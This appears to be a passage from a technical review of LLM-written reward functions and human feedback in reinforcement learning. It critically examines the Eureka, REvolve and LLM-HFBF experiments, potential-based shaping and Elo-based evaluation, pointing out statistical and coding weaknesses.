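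The right weight depends on how much speed the evaluator would give up for a straighter back. The comment does not include that information, and the evaluator may not know it either. At a weight of 50, the reward for straightening from a 30-degree lean to a 10-degree one would offset a loss of nearly 6 metres per second, so standing still could earn the robot as much reward as running.

GPT-4 could also use a threshold, as it did with the 1-metre rule, and set the reward to −1 whenever the lean exceeds 20 degrees. This would settle the choice between the two gaits without any weighing, but the cutoff is arbitrary, since "too far" could equally mean 15 or 25 degrees. The rule also wouldn't reward the robot for reducing a lean of 19 degrees. A robot that is just starting to learn and pitches about wildly would get −1 on most steps however well it moved its legs, which would make it harder to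 learn to run. The final Eureka program has two all-or-nothing rules, one for a low torso and one for fast rotation, which may partly explain why that robot ran more slowly.

The posture term also fails to capture the word "forward", because the cosine is the same for a forward and a backward lean and both are penalised equally. The humanoid's list of measurements includes sideways roll but not forward pitch, so GPT-4 cannot read the direction of the lean directly. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this as a general weakness of rewards written as code. If the available variables omit something important about the task, a program can work exactly as written and still not match what the person intended.

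*Residual Reward Models* (2025) offers some evidence on how LLMs fill such gaps. The researchers asked an LLM once for a walking reward and gave it no feedback. It picked the right three quantities: forward speed, uprightness and torso height. But it treated reasonable values for speed and height as upper limits, penalising walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, neither of which is a mistake in that task.

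People seem to have a similar weakness. Eureka improved on human-written rewards even when they were poor, and Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. If so, comments mostly tell the LLM what to measure, which it already has a sense of, and give it little help with combining the variables. Eureka normally sets the numbers in a reward program by trying hundreds of programs. With one program per round, GPT-4 has to guess them, and a person finds out after training whether the guess was good.

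### What a score tells the LLM, and what a comment tells it

The last humanoid program has ten terms. If the feedback to GPT-4 is only that the program scored lower than the one before, any of the ten could be at fault, or a term could be missing. The comment that the torso is very low narrows the possible causes to two or three and shows that the torso should be higher.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) gives an example about choosing flights. Someone who picks the JetBlue flight from a list may like the airline, the price or the departure time, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Someone who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" has probably told you that the airline matters, though it's still unclear whether they mind paying more.

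In an experiment with Eureka, Ma and colleagues removed the statistics on the separate reward components and left GPT-4 with only the values of the success measure. The average score on nine of the tasks, measured relative to human-written rewards, fell by 28.6 percent. This is only indirect evidence about human comments, because a computer produced the statistics, but it suggests that an LLM revises a program better when it can tell which part to change.

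Scores put candidate programs in order, which comments can't do. An evaluator might write that one robot walks like a duck and that another hops on one foot. Both comments are useful, but neither is enough to decide which program to keep. Finding the best of 16 programs takes at least 15 choices between pairs, even if evaluators never make a mistake, and 16 comments might not identify it at all. The Eureka conversation avoided this problem by having only one program per round. But the system always moves on to the latest version, even if the previous one was better, unless the person notices and objects.

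Scores are also easier to combine than written comments. Ten people's choices can be combined directly into an Elo rating. If six people say a robot's arms barely move and four say they wave about too much, an LLM that condenses these comments into one description has to drop one group's opinion or give contradictory advice.

People can recognise some qualities that they can't describe. Yu and colleagues give "walk gracefully" as an example of a request their system would struggle with. Any system that accepts only written comments would lose an evaluator's judgement of how graceful a walk is.

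Some researchers use the comments themselves to train a reward model. Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback*, argue that language can reveal more about a person's preferences than comparisons do. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) shows how to get many comparisons from one remark about a single clip. If the person says "slower", the method assumes that they would prefer a slower version of the clip to, say, one that keeps further from the table, because they could have asked for that and didn't. This assumption can be wrong, because someone who says "slower" may care just as much about the table and have mentioned the speed only because they noticed it first.

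*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) instead starts with a choice between two clips, to which the person may add a reason, such as "because it avoids collisions". If the robot in the preferred clip was both slower and further from the obstacles, the choice alone could mean that the person prefers slow robots. The stated reason rules that out. This method also trains a reward model. REvolve collects choices too, but its tick boxes don't record the reasons for those choices.

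## How does LLM-HFBF correct biased human scores?

The systems described so far accept people's judgements without checking them. If all of REvolve's evaluators liked fast, close overtaking, GPT-4 would write reward functions that encourage it. Nazir and Banerjee designed LLM-HFBF to catch such judgements before an agent learns from them. It relabels recorded steps whose scores an LLM judges biased, without changing the reward program.

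### One step at a time

The recording comes from a simulated car in highway-v0, a four-lane road with 50 vehicles. Each step already has two numbers, the environment's reward $r_t$ and a feedback score $\hat{r}_t^{HF}$. The LLM is an off-the-shelf Mistral model with about 7 billion parameters. For each step, its prompt contains the car's state before and after, the action, the reward, the lane, a collision flag, the feedback score and three numbers that summarise the trajectory. Mistral returns a verdict, a justification and, if it finds bias, a score of its own. The reward for training is then

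$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + \begin{cases} \hat{r}_t^{HF} & \text{if Mistral accepts the score} \\ \hat{r}_t^{LLM} & \text{if Mistral judges it biased} \end{cases}$$

In Nazir and Banerjee's hypothetical example of a correction from 0.0 to 0.3, the car has not collided and is in a suitable lane, so Mistral can flag the 0.0 as too low. The September 2025 version of the paper has an example of a larger correction, in which the car collided on a step with a feedback score of 4.0 and Mistral replaced the score with −1.5. With the environment's reward of 0.066 included, the total fell from about 4.07 to −1.43.

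Both corrections move the score in a sensible direction, but their size is close to arbitrary because the printed prompt gives no scale for the score. Under Nazir and Banerjee's rules for ideal driving, a car that keeps its lane on a clear road earns between 1 and 5 points per step, so 0.3 is still a poor score.

Mistral also lacks information about the scale of the environment's reward. In another printed example, it called a reward of 0.075 inappropriate because it was positive even though the car had crashed. By default, this simulator rescales its rewards so that the worst crash gets 0 and any step without a crash gets at least 0.67. If the experiment kept that setting, as seems likely from its numbers, 0.075 was already a heavy penalty.

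The three summary numbers come from principal component analysis, which compresses many measurements into a few numbers that keep as much of the variation as possible, in this case 95 percent. Nazir and Banerjee call them an "objective representation" of the car's behaviour, but the feedback score is one of the measurements used, so a biased score shifts the evidence Mistral is supposed to check it against. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the method doesn't determine whether a high value of the third one, labelled "Trajectory Consistency, Stability", means steady or erratic driving. Mistral still cited it as a sign of poor consistency.

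In the collision example, the collision flag was enough to justify rejecting the score of 4.0. A one-line rule against positive scores for collisions would also have caught it, so it would be useful to know how much Mistral adds to such a rule.

### The method it builds on

Nazir and Banerjee present LLM-HFBF as an answer to a weakness in ITERS, a method for environments whose reward may be wrong. ITERS was introduced in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023). The agent trains for a while, and the user then watches its highest-scoring runs. The user marks where any unwanted behaviour starts and ends, and explains the objection by pointing to a feature of the state, an action or a simple rule. For example, someone who dislikes frequent changes of speed can write a rule that counts them.

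The explanation makes one mark go a long way. ITERS generates many variants of the marked stretch, keeping the part that the user objected to and randomising the rest. A neural network $R_s$ learns from these variants to predict how many times the user has marked a given stretch of behaviour. Training then continues with

$$r_t = R_{env}(s_t, a_t) + \lambda R_s(\text{last } l \text{ steps})$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the feedback (and has to be negative if a mark is to count as a penalty). If the user marks the same behaviour in round after round, it costs the agent more each time.

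Nazir and Banerjee object that the network also learns the user's biases. They therefore run an experiment comparing scores that pass through a learned model, as in ITERS, with scores added directly to the reward.

### Rules in place of people

Nazir and Banerjee scored the highway recordings with rules instead of human raters. They wrote three sets of rules that award points for lane changes, collision risk and speed, and treated the totals as human feedback. Each set has 18 entries divided among those three categories, and every step is given the points from one entry in each category.

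The "ideal" rules give 5 points to a car that keeps its lane on a clear road at high speed in light traffic, while the "aggressive" rules give it −2. If the car instead makes two lane changes and accelerates towards a possible collision, the ideal rules give it 1 point and the aggressive rules give it 6.

Researchers often simulate feedback like this, as Gajcin and colleagues did in a highway task whose reward lacked a penalty for lane changes. Their simulated user marked any stretch with more than two lane changes in five steps. Simulated feedback is free, instant and reproducible. The researcher also knows the correct score for every step, which is never possible with a real person.

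However, a simulated user knows exactly what is missing from the reward, which a real user would have to notice. The driving rules use the time to collision from the simulator, which a person would have to judge by eye. They also score every step, without the effects of fatigue. Most importantly, the researcher defines the bias. The aggressive rules reverse the sign of 9 of the 18 ideal entries and deduct 2 points whenever the road ahead is safe, which even an impatient driver would be unlikely to do. Nazir and Banerjee did not test a minor bias, although they conclude that "even minor biases" in human feedback do serious damage.

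In the first version, the other biased profile was called "conservative", but it differed from the aggressive profile in only 4 of the 18 entries and also rewarded lane changes. In September 2025, Nazir and Banerjee replaced it with "reckless adaptive", which differs from the aggressive profile in 12 entries, by one point each. The new name fits better, but neither version tested an overly cautious evaluator, whose bias is probably harder for an LLM to recognise than a preference for near misses.

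### Four identical results

For each source of scores, Nazir and Banerjee trained a policy on the altered rewards and measured its average episodic reward, the environment's own reward summed over a run of up to 40 steps.

| Source of the added scores | First version | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rules, added directly | 28.472 | 28.472 |
| Ideal rules, through a learned model | 28.472 | 27.608 |
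| Mistral's own scores | 28.472 | 28.472 |
| Aggressive rules, corrected by Mistral (LLM-HFBF) | 28.472 | 28.472 |
| Aggressive rules, added directly | 9.006 | 5.863 |
| Aggressive rules, through a learned model | 24.269 | 29.431 |
| Conservative rules, added directly | 7.039 | not tested |
| Conservative rules, through a learned model | 24.269 | not tested |
| Reckless rules, added directly | not tested | 1.840 |
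| Reckless rules, through a learned model | not tested | 25.448 |

Taken at face value, this result is a complete success for LLM-HFBF. Learning directly from the aggressive scores ruins the car's driving, and Mistral's corrections restore it to the level the car reaches with ideal feedback.

The tie is suspicious, though, because four arms of the first version agree to three decimal places even though their policies learned from quite different numbers. Most likely, all four cars behaved in the same simple way in the same test runs. They lasted all 40 steps and scored exactly zero for "feedback misalignment", which counts lane changes among other things, so none of them ever changed lane.

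A reward of 28.472 does not look optimal either. The printed reward terms add up to at most 0.5 per step, or 20 over a run, so the simulator must have rescaled them. Under its default rescaling, a car that never crashes earns at least 26.7, even if it drives slowly in the left lane, and a perfect run earns 40. The four cars were close to the bottom of that range. Their average speed was at most about 22 metres per second, while 30 would have earned the full bonus. Training lasted only 10,000 steps, which may have been too short to learn much more than keeping a lane at low speed.

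If so, the experiment can show that some scores prevent the car from learning this behaviour, but it can't distinguish good scores from merely harmless ones. It would help a lot to also test a policy trained on the environment's reward with no feedback. If that car also got 28.472, then deleting the aggressive scores would work as well as correcting them. This is a real possibility because Nazir and Banerjee judged the car by the same environment reward it started with, and on that measure feedback can make learning easier but cannot correct the goal.

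The tests also seem to be small. Every average run length is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be with five test runs per policy. The result for direct aggressive scores fell from 9.006 to 5.863 between the versions, so either the rules changed or chance can move a result by three points. The gap between 28 and 6 is too large for chance to explain, but the gaps among results between 25 and 29 may not be.

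Nazir and Banerjee suggest that the learned model acts as a buffer against bias, and in both versions it did far better with biased scores than direct addition did. In the September 2025 version, the best result in the table came from aggressive scores passed through a learned model. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that such models inherit and may amplify bias. A simpler explanation is that the network learned very little and gave nearly every step the same score, so the car mostly followed the environment's reward. The identical results for aggressive and conservative scores in the first version would fit that explanation. If so, the learned model would weaken good feedback as much as biased feedback.

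Nazir and Banerjee also built two harder situations, a congested right lane and a slow vehicle blocking the middle lane. Mistral's own scores again tied exactly with the ideal rules, at 14.174 and 13.299, and on average the cars lasted only about 20 of the 40 steps. This comparison omits LLM-HFBF. The paper's formula applies the correction only to aggressive scores, so nobody has shown that the correction can repair conservative or reckless ones.

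### The robot arm

The September 2025 version adds a second task, Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm must reach a target. The reward is negative, and closer to zero is better. The ideal rules scored −38.210, the aggressive rules −80.336 and the reckless rules −30.009. Reckless feedback therefore beat ideal feedback by about 21 percent, but Nazir and Banerjee report this as a 21 percent degradation.

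The arm reached −11.637 when trained on Mistral's own scores and −12.164 with LLM-HFBF, both much better than the −38 or so it reached with the ideal rules. The LLM therefore did very well at training the arm, but the result is harder to interpret as evidence of bias correction. If Mistral had removed the bias and kept the rest of the evaluator's judgement, the arm might have ended up near −38. Instead, LLM-HFBF produced almost the same result as Mistral's own scores, which suggests that the evaluator's scores had little influence left after correction.

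Because the scores were simulated, researchers could settle this by comparing the aggressive score, Mistral's replacement and the ideal score at every step. Nazir and Banerjee report how the trained agents performed, but not how many scores Mistral replaced or how many of the replacements were closer to the ideal. *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* describes a similar check, in which researchers compared an LLM's judgements of single steps with human annotations of recorded play in MiniHack, a dungeon game.

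### Bias or preference?

An evaluator who gives −1 to every lane change may be a nervous passenger who overrates the danger, or may be choosing a car for someone who gets carsick and actually want it to avoid lane changes. Mistral cannot distinguish the two cases because the score is the same.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) assumes that a person's desires are consistent with some reward function $r_H$, and that their feedback on an example $x_i$ is $y_i = f(x_i, \epsilon_i)$, where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. Preferences are then part of $r_H$, while biases are part of $f$, the imperfect process that turns desires into feedback. A system that receives only $y_i$ could attribute the same scores to an unusual preference reported accurately or to an ordinary one reported badly.

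LLM-HFBF decides whether a human score is biased by comparing it with Mistral's own standard of good driving. The printed prompt doesn't define bias, describe the evaluator or state what they want. It also covers one step at a time, whereas a bias is a pattern over many steps. A "biased" verdict therefore means little more than that the score differs from Mistral's standard. Nearly everyone would agree with that verdict for a collision scored at 4.0, but most disagreements about driving style are less clear-cut. Nazir and Banerjee describe the simulated profiles as reflecting "different human preferences", yet treat two of the three as errors.

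Asking evaluators for their reasons, as ITERS does, could distinguish the nervous passenger from the considerate one. So could a second question, such as "Would you still object if the lane change were perfectly safe?" Mistral could also flag the disagreement and let the evaluator decide. That would take more of the evaluator's time, but it would keep a legitimate preference from being overridden unnoticed.

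### Detecting bias statistically

Another way to find bias is to measure what each judgement does to a learned reward model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, did this for chatbots, where people choose the better of two answers and a reward model learns from the choices. Their method needs a small set of trusted choices. For every other choice, it estimates whether giving that choice slightly more weight in training would increase the model's error on the trusted set:

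$$\mathcal{I}(d_i) = -\nabla L_{val}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ describes how choice $d_i$ changes the model's settings, $H^{-1}$ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains those settings, and $\nabla L_{val}$ describes how the error on the trusted set changes with them. A large positive value means that the choice moves the model away from the trusted judgements.

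To test the method, Min and colleagues planted biases in a set of 15,000 real choices. In one experiment, they flipped 6.56 percent of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another, 4.17 percent to favour flattering ones. These biases are much subtler than a set of rules with half its signs reversed. The influence method found the flipped labels better than several alternatives did, including GPT-4o acting as a detector. This is some evidence against relying on an LLM's verdict alone, although GPT-4o was judging chatbot answers and Mistral was judging driving.

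Min and colleagues then applied the method to the original data, without planted errors. Human annotators checked 100 of the choices it flagged and found 47 mislabelled. The method is therefore a good way to choose which labels people should recheck, but a poor way to correct them automatically, because replacing all 100 would have made 53 correct labels wrong.

A trusted set can still reflect its makers' biases and preferences, but other people can inspect it. To detect a bias towards length, Min and colleagues collected 2,629 choices in which the better answer was concise. Somebody who likes long answers can read those choices and object to them. LLM-HFBF relies instead on a standard implicit in Mistral, which can't be inspected in the same way.

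Statistical detection needs a learned reward model, so it can't check scores that go straight into the reward, and it needs trusted judgements to compare against. The highway experiment would not meet these requirements. When several people judge the same behaviour, their agreement can partly replace trusted judgements. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes methods for combining labels from several annotators to reduce noise, and notes that researchers have extended the Bradley-Terry model, the usual model for choices between pairs, to crowds. REvolve's ten evaluators would be enough to try this. But agreement can't reveal a bias that everyone shares, and it makes a minority preference look like an error.

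### Can the agent ignore a bad score?

If nobody can reliably identify the biased scores, the next best option is to add scores in a way that makes bias harmless. LLM-HFBF's formula doesn't do this, because it adds a separate number to the reward at every step and the agent maximises the sum.

Under the reckless rules, a car that keeps its lane at medium speed in dense traffic, with no collision in prospect, gets −4 per step. Adding about 0.7 from the environment makes that −3.3, or −132 over 40 steps if we ignore the discount. If the car crashes on the third step instead, it loses only about 8.5 points, because the deductions stop when the run ends. The car could also avoid most of the losses by swerving or by accelerating towards other vehicles. The policy trained on these scores lasted 3.0 steps on average. Reckless driving must explain some of that, but the car also has a reason to end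 the run early because it loses so many points on an uneventful journey.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a bonus repeated at every step encourages an agent to prolong a run. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone is less dangerous but can still change which behaviour is best.

Potential-based shaping, which would have made it pointless for the CoastRunners boat to circle, avoids these problems too. Call the score of a state $\Phi(s)$, its potential. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

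$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the usual discount. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards are

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each state in the middle appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus. If the run goes on indefinitely and the potential is bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to nothing. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. An evaluator who loves tailgating can give it a high potential, but whatever the car gains when it closes up on another vehicle, it pays back when it drops behind.

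Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply this to scores from an LLM, using its rating of how much progress a state represents as the potential. They argue that the best policy then stays the same however inaccurate the scores are, although bad scores may slow learning. Text2Reward and Eureka offer no such guarantee. Hounwanou and colleagues checked the claim on a task with three states, in which an agent can step forward twice to earn 1 point or stay where it is and lose 0.1. They tried four sets of potentials, one with values 10 to 20 times the real reward, and stepping forward remained the best policy each time.

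The guarantee depends on a condition that Hounwanou and colleagues did not impose. If a run can end, every final state must have a potential of zero, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). With all potentials set to 1, Hounwanou and colleagues report a best return of 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, and the 0.81 comes from the final state. The best policy stayed the same in their four examples, but other potentials can change it. If the final state has a potential of −10 and the others have 0, walking to the finish returns 0.9 − 8.1 = −7.2, while standing still forever returns −1, so the best policy changes. In a driving task, a crash is a final state, and an LLM that gave crash scenes a high potential could make crashing worthwhile.

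A second gap arises because, in the full system, the LLM also divides the task into subgoals and scores progress towards the current one. When the agent completes a subgoal, the formula adds the potential measured against the old subgoal, but on the next step it subtracts the potential measured against the new one, so the two don't cancel. If the rating drops from 1 to 0 at the switch, the agent keeps a bonus for completing the subgoal, whether or not the subgoal was useful. This could matter in practice, since in a test on 20 small tasks the LLM's plans had 8 subgoals on average, of which 5.3 matched nothing in the reference solutions (by a rather crude comparison of words). Measuring the added potential against the new subgoal would restore the cancellation.

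Both gaps can be closed, and other work suggests the approach is practical. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives its shaping rewards from plans written by an LLM. The potential can also change during training without losing the guarantee, so an evaluator could revise their scores between rounds. But LLM-HFBF's scores would need some conversion, because they reflect the car's actions as well as its state, while a standard potential depends only on the state. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that if a potential also depends on the action, the agent must add the potential back whenever it chooses an action, or the best policy may change.

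The more serious limitation is that the guarantee keeps the best policy under the environment's reward unchanged even when that reward is wrong. In one of Gajcin and colleagues' tasks, an agent on a small grid gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step forward, while turning on the spot is free, so it learns to turn forever. A user can easily see that this is wrong, and ITERS lets them add a penalty for turning. If the user could give feedback only through a potential, no feedback would make walking to the goal the better policy. Potential-based shaping therefore suits someone who trusts the reward and wants the agent to learn it faster. Someone trying to correct the reward needs scores that can change the best policy, but a biased evaluator's scores can then change it too.

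## Does human feedback bring behaviour closer to what people want?

Human feedback can make a reward function worse as well as better, so it is worth collecting only if it usually improves behaviour. The LLM-HFBF experiments can't show whether it does, because their "human" scores came from hand-written rules. Hazra and colleagues came much closer to testing this with REvolve, running the same search with and without real human evaluators.

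### With and without people

The three simulated tasks require a car to drive for 1,000 steps, a humanoid to run upright for 1,000 steps, and a robotic hand to turn a door handle and open the door within 400 steps. REvolve Auto, the version without human feedback, ranks the programs by a hand-written success measure and gives GPT-4 statistics on the reward components instead of the evaluators' ticks. Hazra and colleagues also ran Eureka with and without human feedback.

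Hazra and colleagues also trained a policy on an expert-written reward for each task. They tuned the weights of the driving reward's terms with an exhaustive search, which made it a strong baseline. The expert rewards for the other two tasks came with the simulation software. An expert human also drove the simulated car for comparison. Training took so much computation that they used only two random seeds.

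REvolve with human feedback scored higher than REvolve Auto on the hand-written measure in all three tasks. Its best driving program scored 0.84, against 0.81 for REvolve Auto, and its best program for the hand scored 0.81 against 0.64. Its best humanoid averaged a speed of 5.67, against 4.71.

This is surprising because REvolve Auto uses that measure to choose its programs and REvolve doesn't. Perhaps people evaluating the running robots favour a steady gait that later becomes a fast one, while a search on speed alone keeps robots that lunge. With two seeds, the result could also be luck, especially in driving, where the difference is small.

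The humanoid trained with human feedback was 20 percent faster here, so evaluators may have preferred it simply for its speed. This also makes it harder to tell whether feedback brought the behaviour closer to what people intended. The clearest sign that people's judgement captures something a measure misses would be a policy they prefer even though it scores worse, like the slower humanoid that students preferred in the Eureka study.

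### A ranking by new evaluators

For the final comparison, Hazra and colleagues took the best policy from each method and showed clips of these policies in pairs to evaluators who had not taken part in the search. The evaluators' choices gave the following Elo scores, again starting at 1500.

| Policy | Driving | Humanoid | Robotic hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
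| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

REvolve with human feedback ranked first among the trained policies every time. The Elo formula converts the rating gap between human and automated feedback into how often evaluators should prefer the higher-rated policy. In driving, REvolve's 46-point lead means they should prefer the human-feedback policy $1/(1 + 10^{-46/400})$, or about 57 percent, of the time.

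| Human over automated feedback | Driving | Humanoid | Robotic hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve | 46 points, 57% | 72 points, 60% | 70 points, 60% |
| Eureka | 88 points, 62% | 123 points, 67% | 79 points, 61% |

Out of 100 pairs of driving clips, evaluators should choose the car trained with human feedback about 57 times. That is a modest preference, well below the rate of about 74 percent implied by the gap between REvolve and the expert-written rewards in every task.

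The scores of the four LLM methods also allow a comparison that Hazra and colleagues don't state. In driving, adding human feedback to Eureka Auto raises its score by 88 points, switching to evolutionary search raises it by 118, and doing both raises it by 164. For the humanoid, human feedback adds 123 points and evolutionary search adds 80. Human feedback adds more to Eureka than to REvolve in all three tasks, so a better search may partly make up for a lack of human feedback. This is uncertain because the ratings are rough.

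### How far to trust the percentages

An Elo score depends on how many comparisons a policy has been through. A policy that starts at 1500 and beats six opponents in a row, all rated 1500, reaches 1586, which is the top score in two of the three rankings. A policy that evaluators chose 62 percent of the time over hundreds of comparisons could have the same score. REvolve finished 178 or 179 points above the expert-written reward in all three tasks. It would be quite a coincidence if the car, the runner and the hand had all really improved by the same amount, and a limited number of comparisons might explain the similar gaps.

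The order of the comparisons also matters, and much more over ten matches than over two. If evaluators prefer policy A to policy B in six of ten comparisons, A finishes 6 points behind B when its wins all come first and 90 points ahead when they all come last. These are the most extreme orders, but A wins six comparisons in both. The 46-point gap in driving falls well inside that range.

More comparisons would not fully solve the problem, because each new choice keeps moving the scores. If two policies are equally good and the constant $K$ is 32, as it was during the search, their scores will typically differ by about 75 points, however many comparisons evaluators make. Fitting the scores to all the choices at once, instead of updating them after each one, would remove both this fluctuation and the dependence on order. Reporting how often evaluators chose one policy over the other would do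 the same.

Each gap between human and automated feedback is weak evidence on its own, but all six favour human feedback, which is more persuasive. If the ratings were pure noise, that would happen about once in 64 times. This calculation only accounts for chance in the evaluators' choices, however. Each score comes from one trained policy, and another run of the search might have produced a better or worse one.

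The percentages are harder to interpret because the Elo formula counts a tie as half a win. A rate of 57 percent could mean that evaluators preferred REvolve's car in 14 percent of comparisons and saw no difference in the other 86 percent.

### Two unfamiliar roads

Hazra and colleagues also tested whether the best reward function from each method transfers, by using it to train new policies from scratch in two other driving environments. The first has lanes and a completely different landscape, but similar traffic. The second has more traffic, with several cars manoeuvring.

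| Driver or reward function | First environment: measure | First: steps out of 1,500 | Second environment: measure | Second: steps out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 1,500 ± 0 | 0.75 ± 0.04 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| REvolve | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 1,146 ± 297 | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 135 ± 31 |
| Eureka | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 759 ± 167 | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 99 ± 28 |
| Expert-written | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 710 ± 199 | 0.48 ± 0.02 | 71 ± 22 |

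REvolve's reward function did best of the three in both environments. In the first, the car trained on it completed about three quarters of the run on average, while the cars trained on the other two completed about half.

In the second, all three trained cars did badly. REvolve's lasted 135 steps, while the human driver completed all 1,000. Yet the hand-written measure scores the two similarly, at 0.68 and 0.75, apparently because it gives a lot of credit for driving well up to the crash. REvolve's small lead over REvolve Auto on this measure, 0.84 against 0.81, is therefore weak evidence of how safely either car drives.

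Hazra and colleagues suspect that the car's visual system sometimes fails to detect oncoming traffic. If so, no reward function could fix the problem.

REvolve and Eureka both used human feedback here, and the comparison leaves out REvolve Auto, so it tests two ways of searching. It does not show whether people's judgement helped the reward function carry over to new roads. That would have been useful to know, because a reward that people have shaped to look right on one road might carry over better or worse than a formula.

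### Why might people's judgement help?

One explanation is that judging behaviour is easier than specifying it. The food-and-water task that Booth and colleagues gave to experts shows how easily specifying goes wrong, though it doesn't show that judging is easier. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 encoded the task when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One expert gave 0.5 points for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty. This worked when the food was close, but when it was far away, the best policy was to stay in that state and never eat.

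Only 30 percent of the experts mentioned that rewards add up over time, and Booth and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts who gave feedback to a learning agent were just as short-sighted. This is a good reason to show people whole clips, as REvolve does. An evaluator comparing two clips judges the whole stretch of driving and doesn't have to decide what a single step is worth. GPT-4 still has to assign those values in the reward function, and it could make the same mistake as the experts.

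Another explanation is that people making comparisons don't have to keep to a common scale. The evidence on this is mixed. Christiano and colleagues found people more consistent when they compared clips than when they scored them. But *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work on language models, cites two studies from before the LLM era in which ratings on a scale were more useful than choices between pairs. Unlike a choice, a rating also shows how much better something is. Hazra and colleagues did not test REvolve with ratings.

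Comments may help because they identify the part of the program that needs changing. If so, the winning programs should show changes in those parts.

### What the winning programs reward

The driving program that Hazra and colleagues report as their best adds up components for smooth steering, staying in the middle of the road and speed, then clips the total to 1. The speed component alone is between 1.5 and 1.8 whenever the car is travelling at 9 to 10.5 metres per second, so in that range the reward is exactly 1 however the car steers, unless it crashes. The smoothness component affects the reward only outside that range, where the speed component drops to 0.24. REvolve's printed examples of crossover have the same clipping problem, but this program is complete.

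Evaluators who asked for smoother steering could therefore have received a program whose smoothness component does nothing during normal driving. The steering may still have become smoother, because a car that swerves is more likely to crash.

The best humanoid program includes a penalty meant to encourage a stable torso. The penalty should measure how much the torso's orientation varies over time, but it actually measures how much the four numbers describing the orientation at one moment differ from each other, which has little to do with stability. The mistake is harmless because the penalty never exceeds 0.0125 per step, while running at 5.67 earns about 0.76.

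The best program for the hand even has a component that points the wrong way:

`dist_cost = -np.exp(-palm_to_handle / dist_temp)`

With `dist_temp` at 10, this term is −1 when the palm is on the handle and −0.95 when it is half a metre away, so the reward is slightly higher when the hand is farther from the handle. The hand still learned to open the door, presumably because opening it earns 100 points.

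The car, the runner and the hand still behaved well, as the evaluators said. But this weakens the idea that comments work by getting the right component fixed. In all three programs, the components that matter are obvious ones, such as speed, staying upright and opening the door, which an LLM could have found in the task description. It seems at least as likely that GPT-4 wrote many programs of varying quality and the evaluators picked the ones that happened to train well.

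The automated version's best reward function for driving has a similar flaw. It gives the full reward to any car that moves faster than 4.5 metres per second, has 20 metres of clear road ahead and hasn't crashed. This standard is looser than REvolve's, which could be why evaluators slightly preferred REvolve's car.

### What the experiments don't separate

When Hazra and colleagues removed human feedback from REvolve, they changed both the scores used to rank the programs and the text given to GPT-4. Separating the two effects would require two more versions. In one, people would choose between clips and GPT-4 would get only the training statistics. In the other, the hand-written measure would rank the programs and GPT-4 would get people's comments. If the comments account for most of the benefit of human feedback, the second version should perform almost as well as the full system. Their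 ablation can't separate the effects because it varied crossover and mutation, not the feedback.

The automated feedback differed from the human feedback in what it covered as well as in its source. For the humanoid, the automatic measure is little more than average speed, and for the hand it is the number of steps needed to open the door. Human evaluators could comment on much more. The driving measure is broader and includes collisions, speed and distance. Hazra and colleagues use this to explain why REvolve Auto did relatively well at driving, and the gap in the REvolve row of the table is smallest there. The Eureka row fits this explanation less well, because its smallest gap is for the hand.

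If the explanation is right, though, part of the apparent value of human judgement comes from giving GPT-4 a longer list of qualities to consider. A short program could test this by marking "smooth steering" as unsatisfactory whenever the wheel moved too much. If GPT-4 did as well with the program's marks as with people's, the gain would come from the information about steering, regardless of who supplied it. This test would be impossible for a quality that nobody knows how to measure, such as whether a gait looks natural, and people should have the clearest advantage there.

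### Would other people, or other learners, agree?

A search guided by people's choices for seven generations may produce results tailored to those particular people. The fresh group of evaluators is a good safeguard against this. It also removes the inflation that comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores, because the winner is rated again, starting from 1500.

However, the new evaluators used the same interface and judged the same kind of clip, so the comparison would not reveal a preference that both groups share or anything that neither group could see. Hazra and colleagues recruited volunteers as evaluators. If most of them were, for example, young researchers used to watching simulated robots, a second group of young researchers would tend to agree with them. Showing the clips to older drivers or to people who rarely travel by car would be a harder test.

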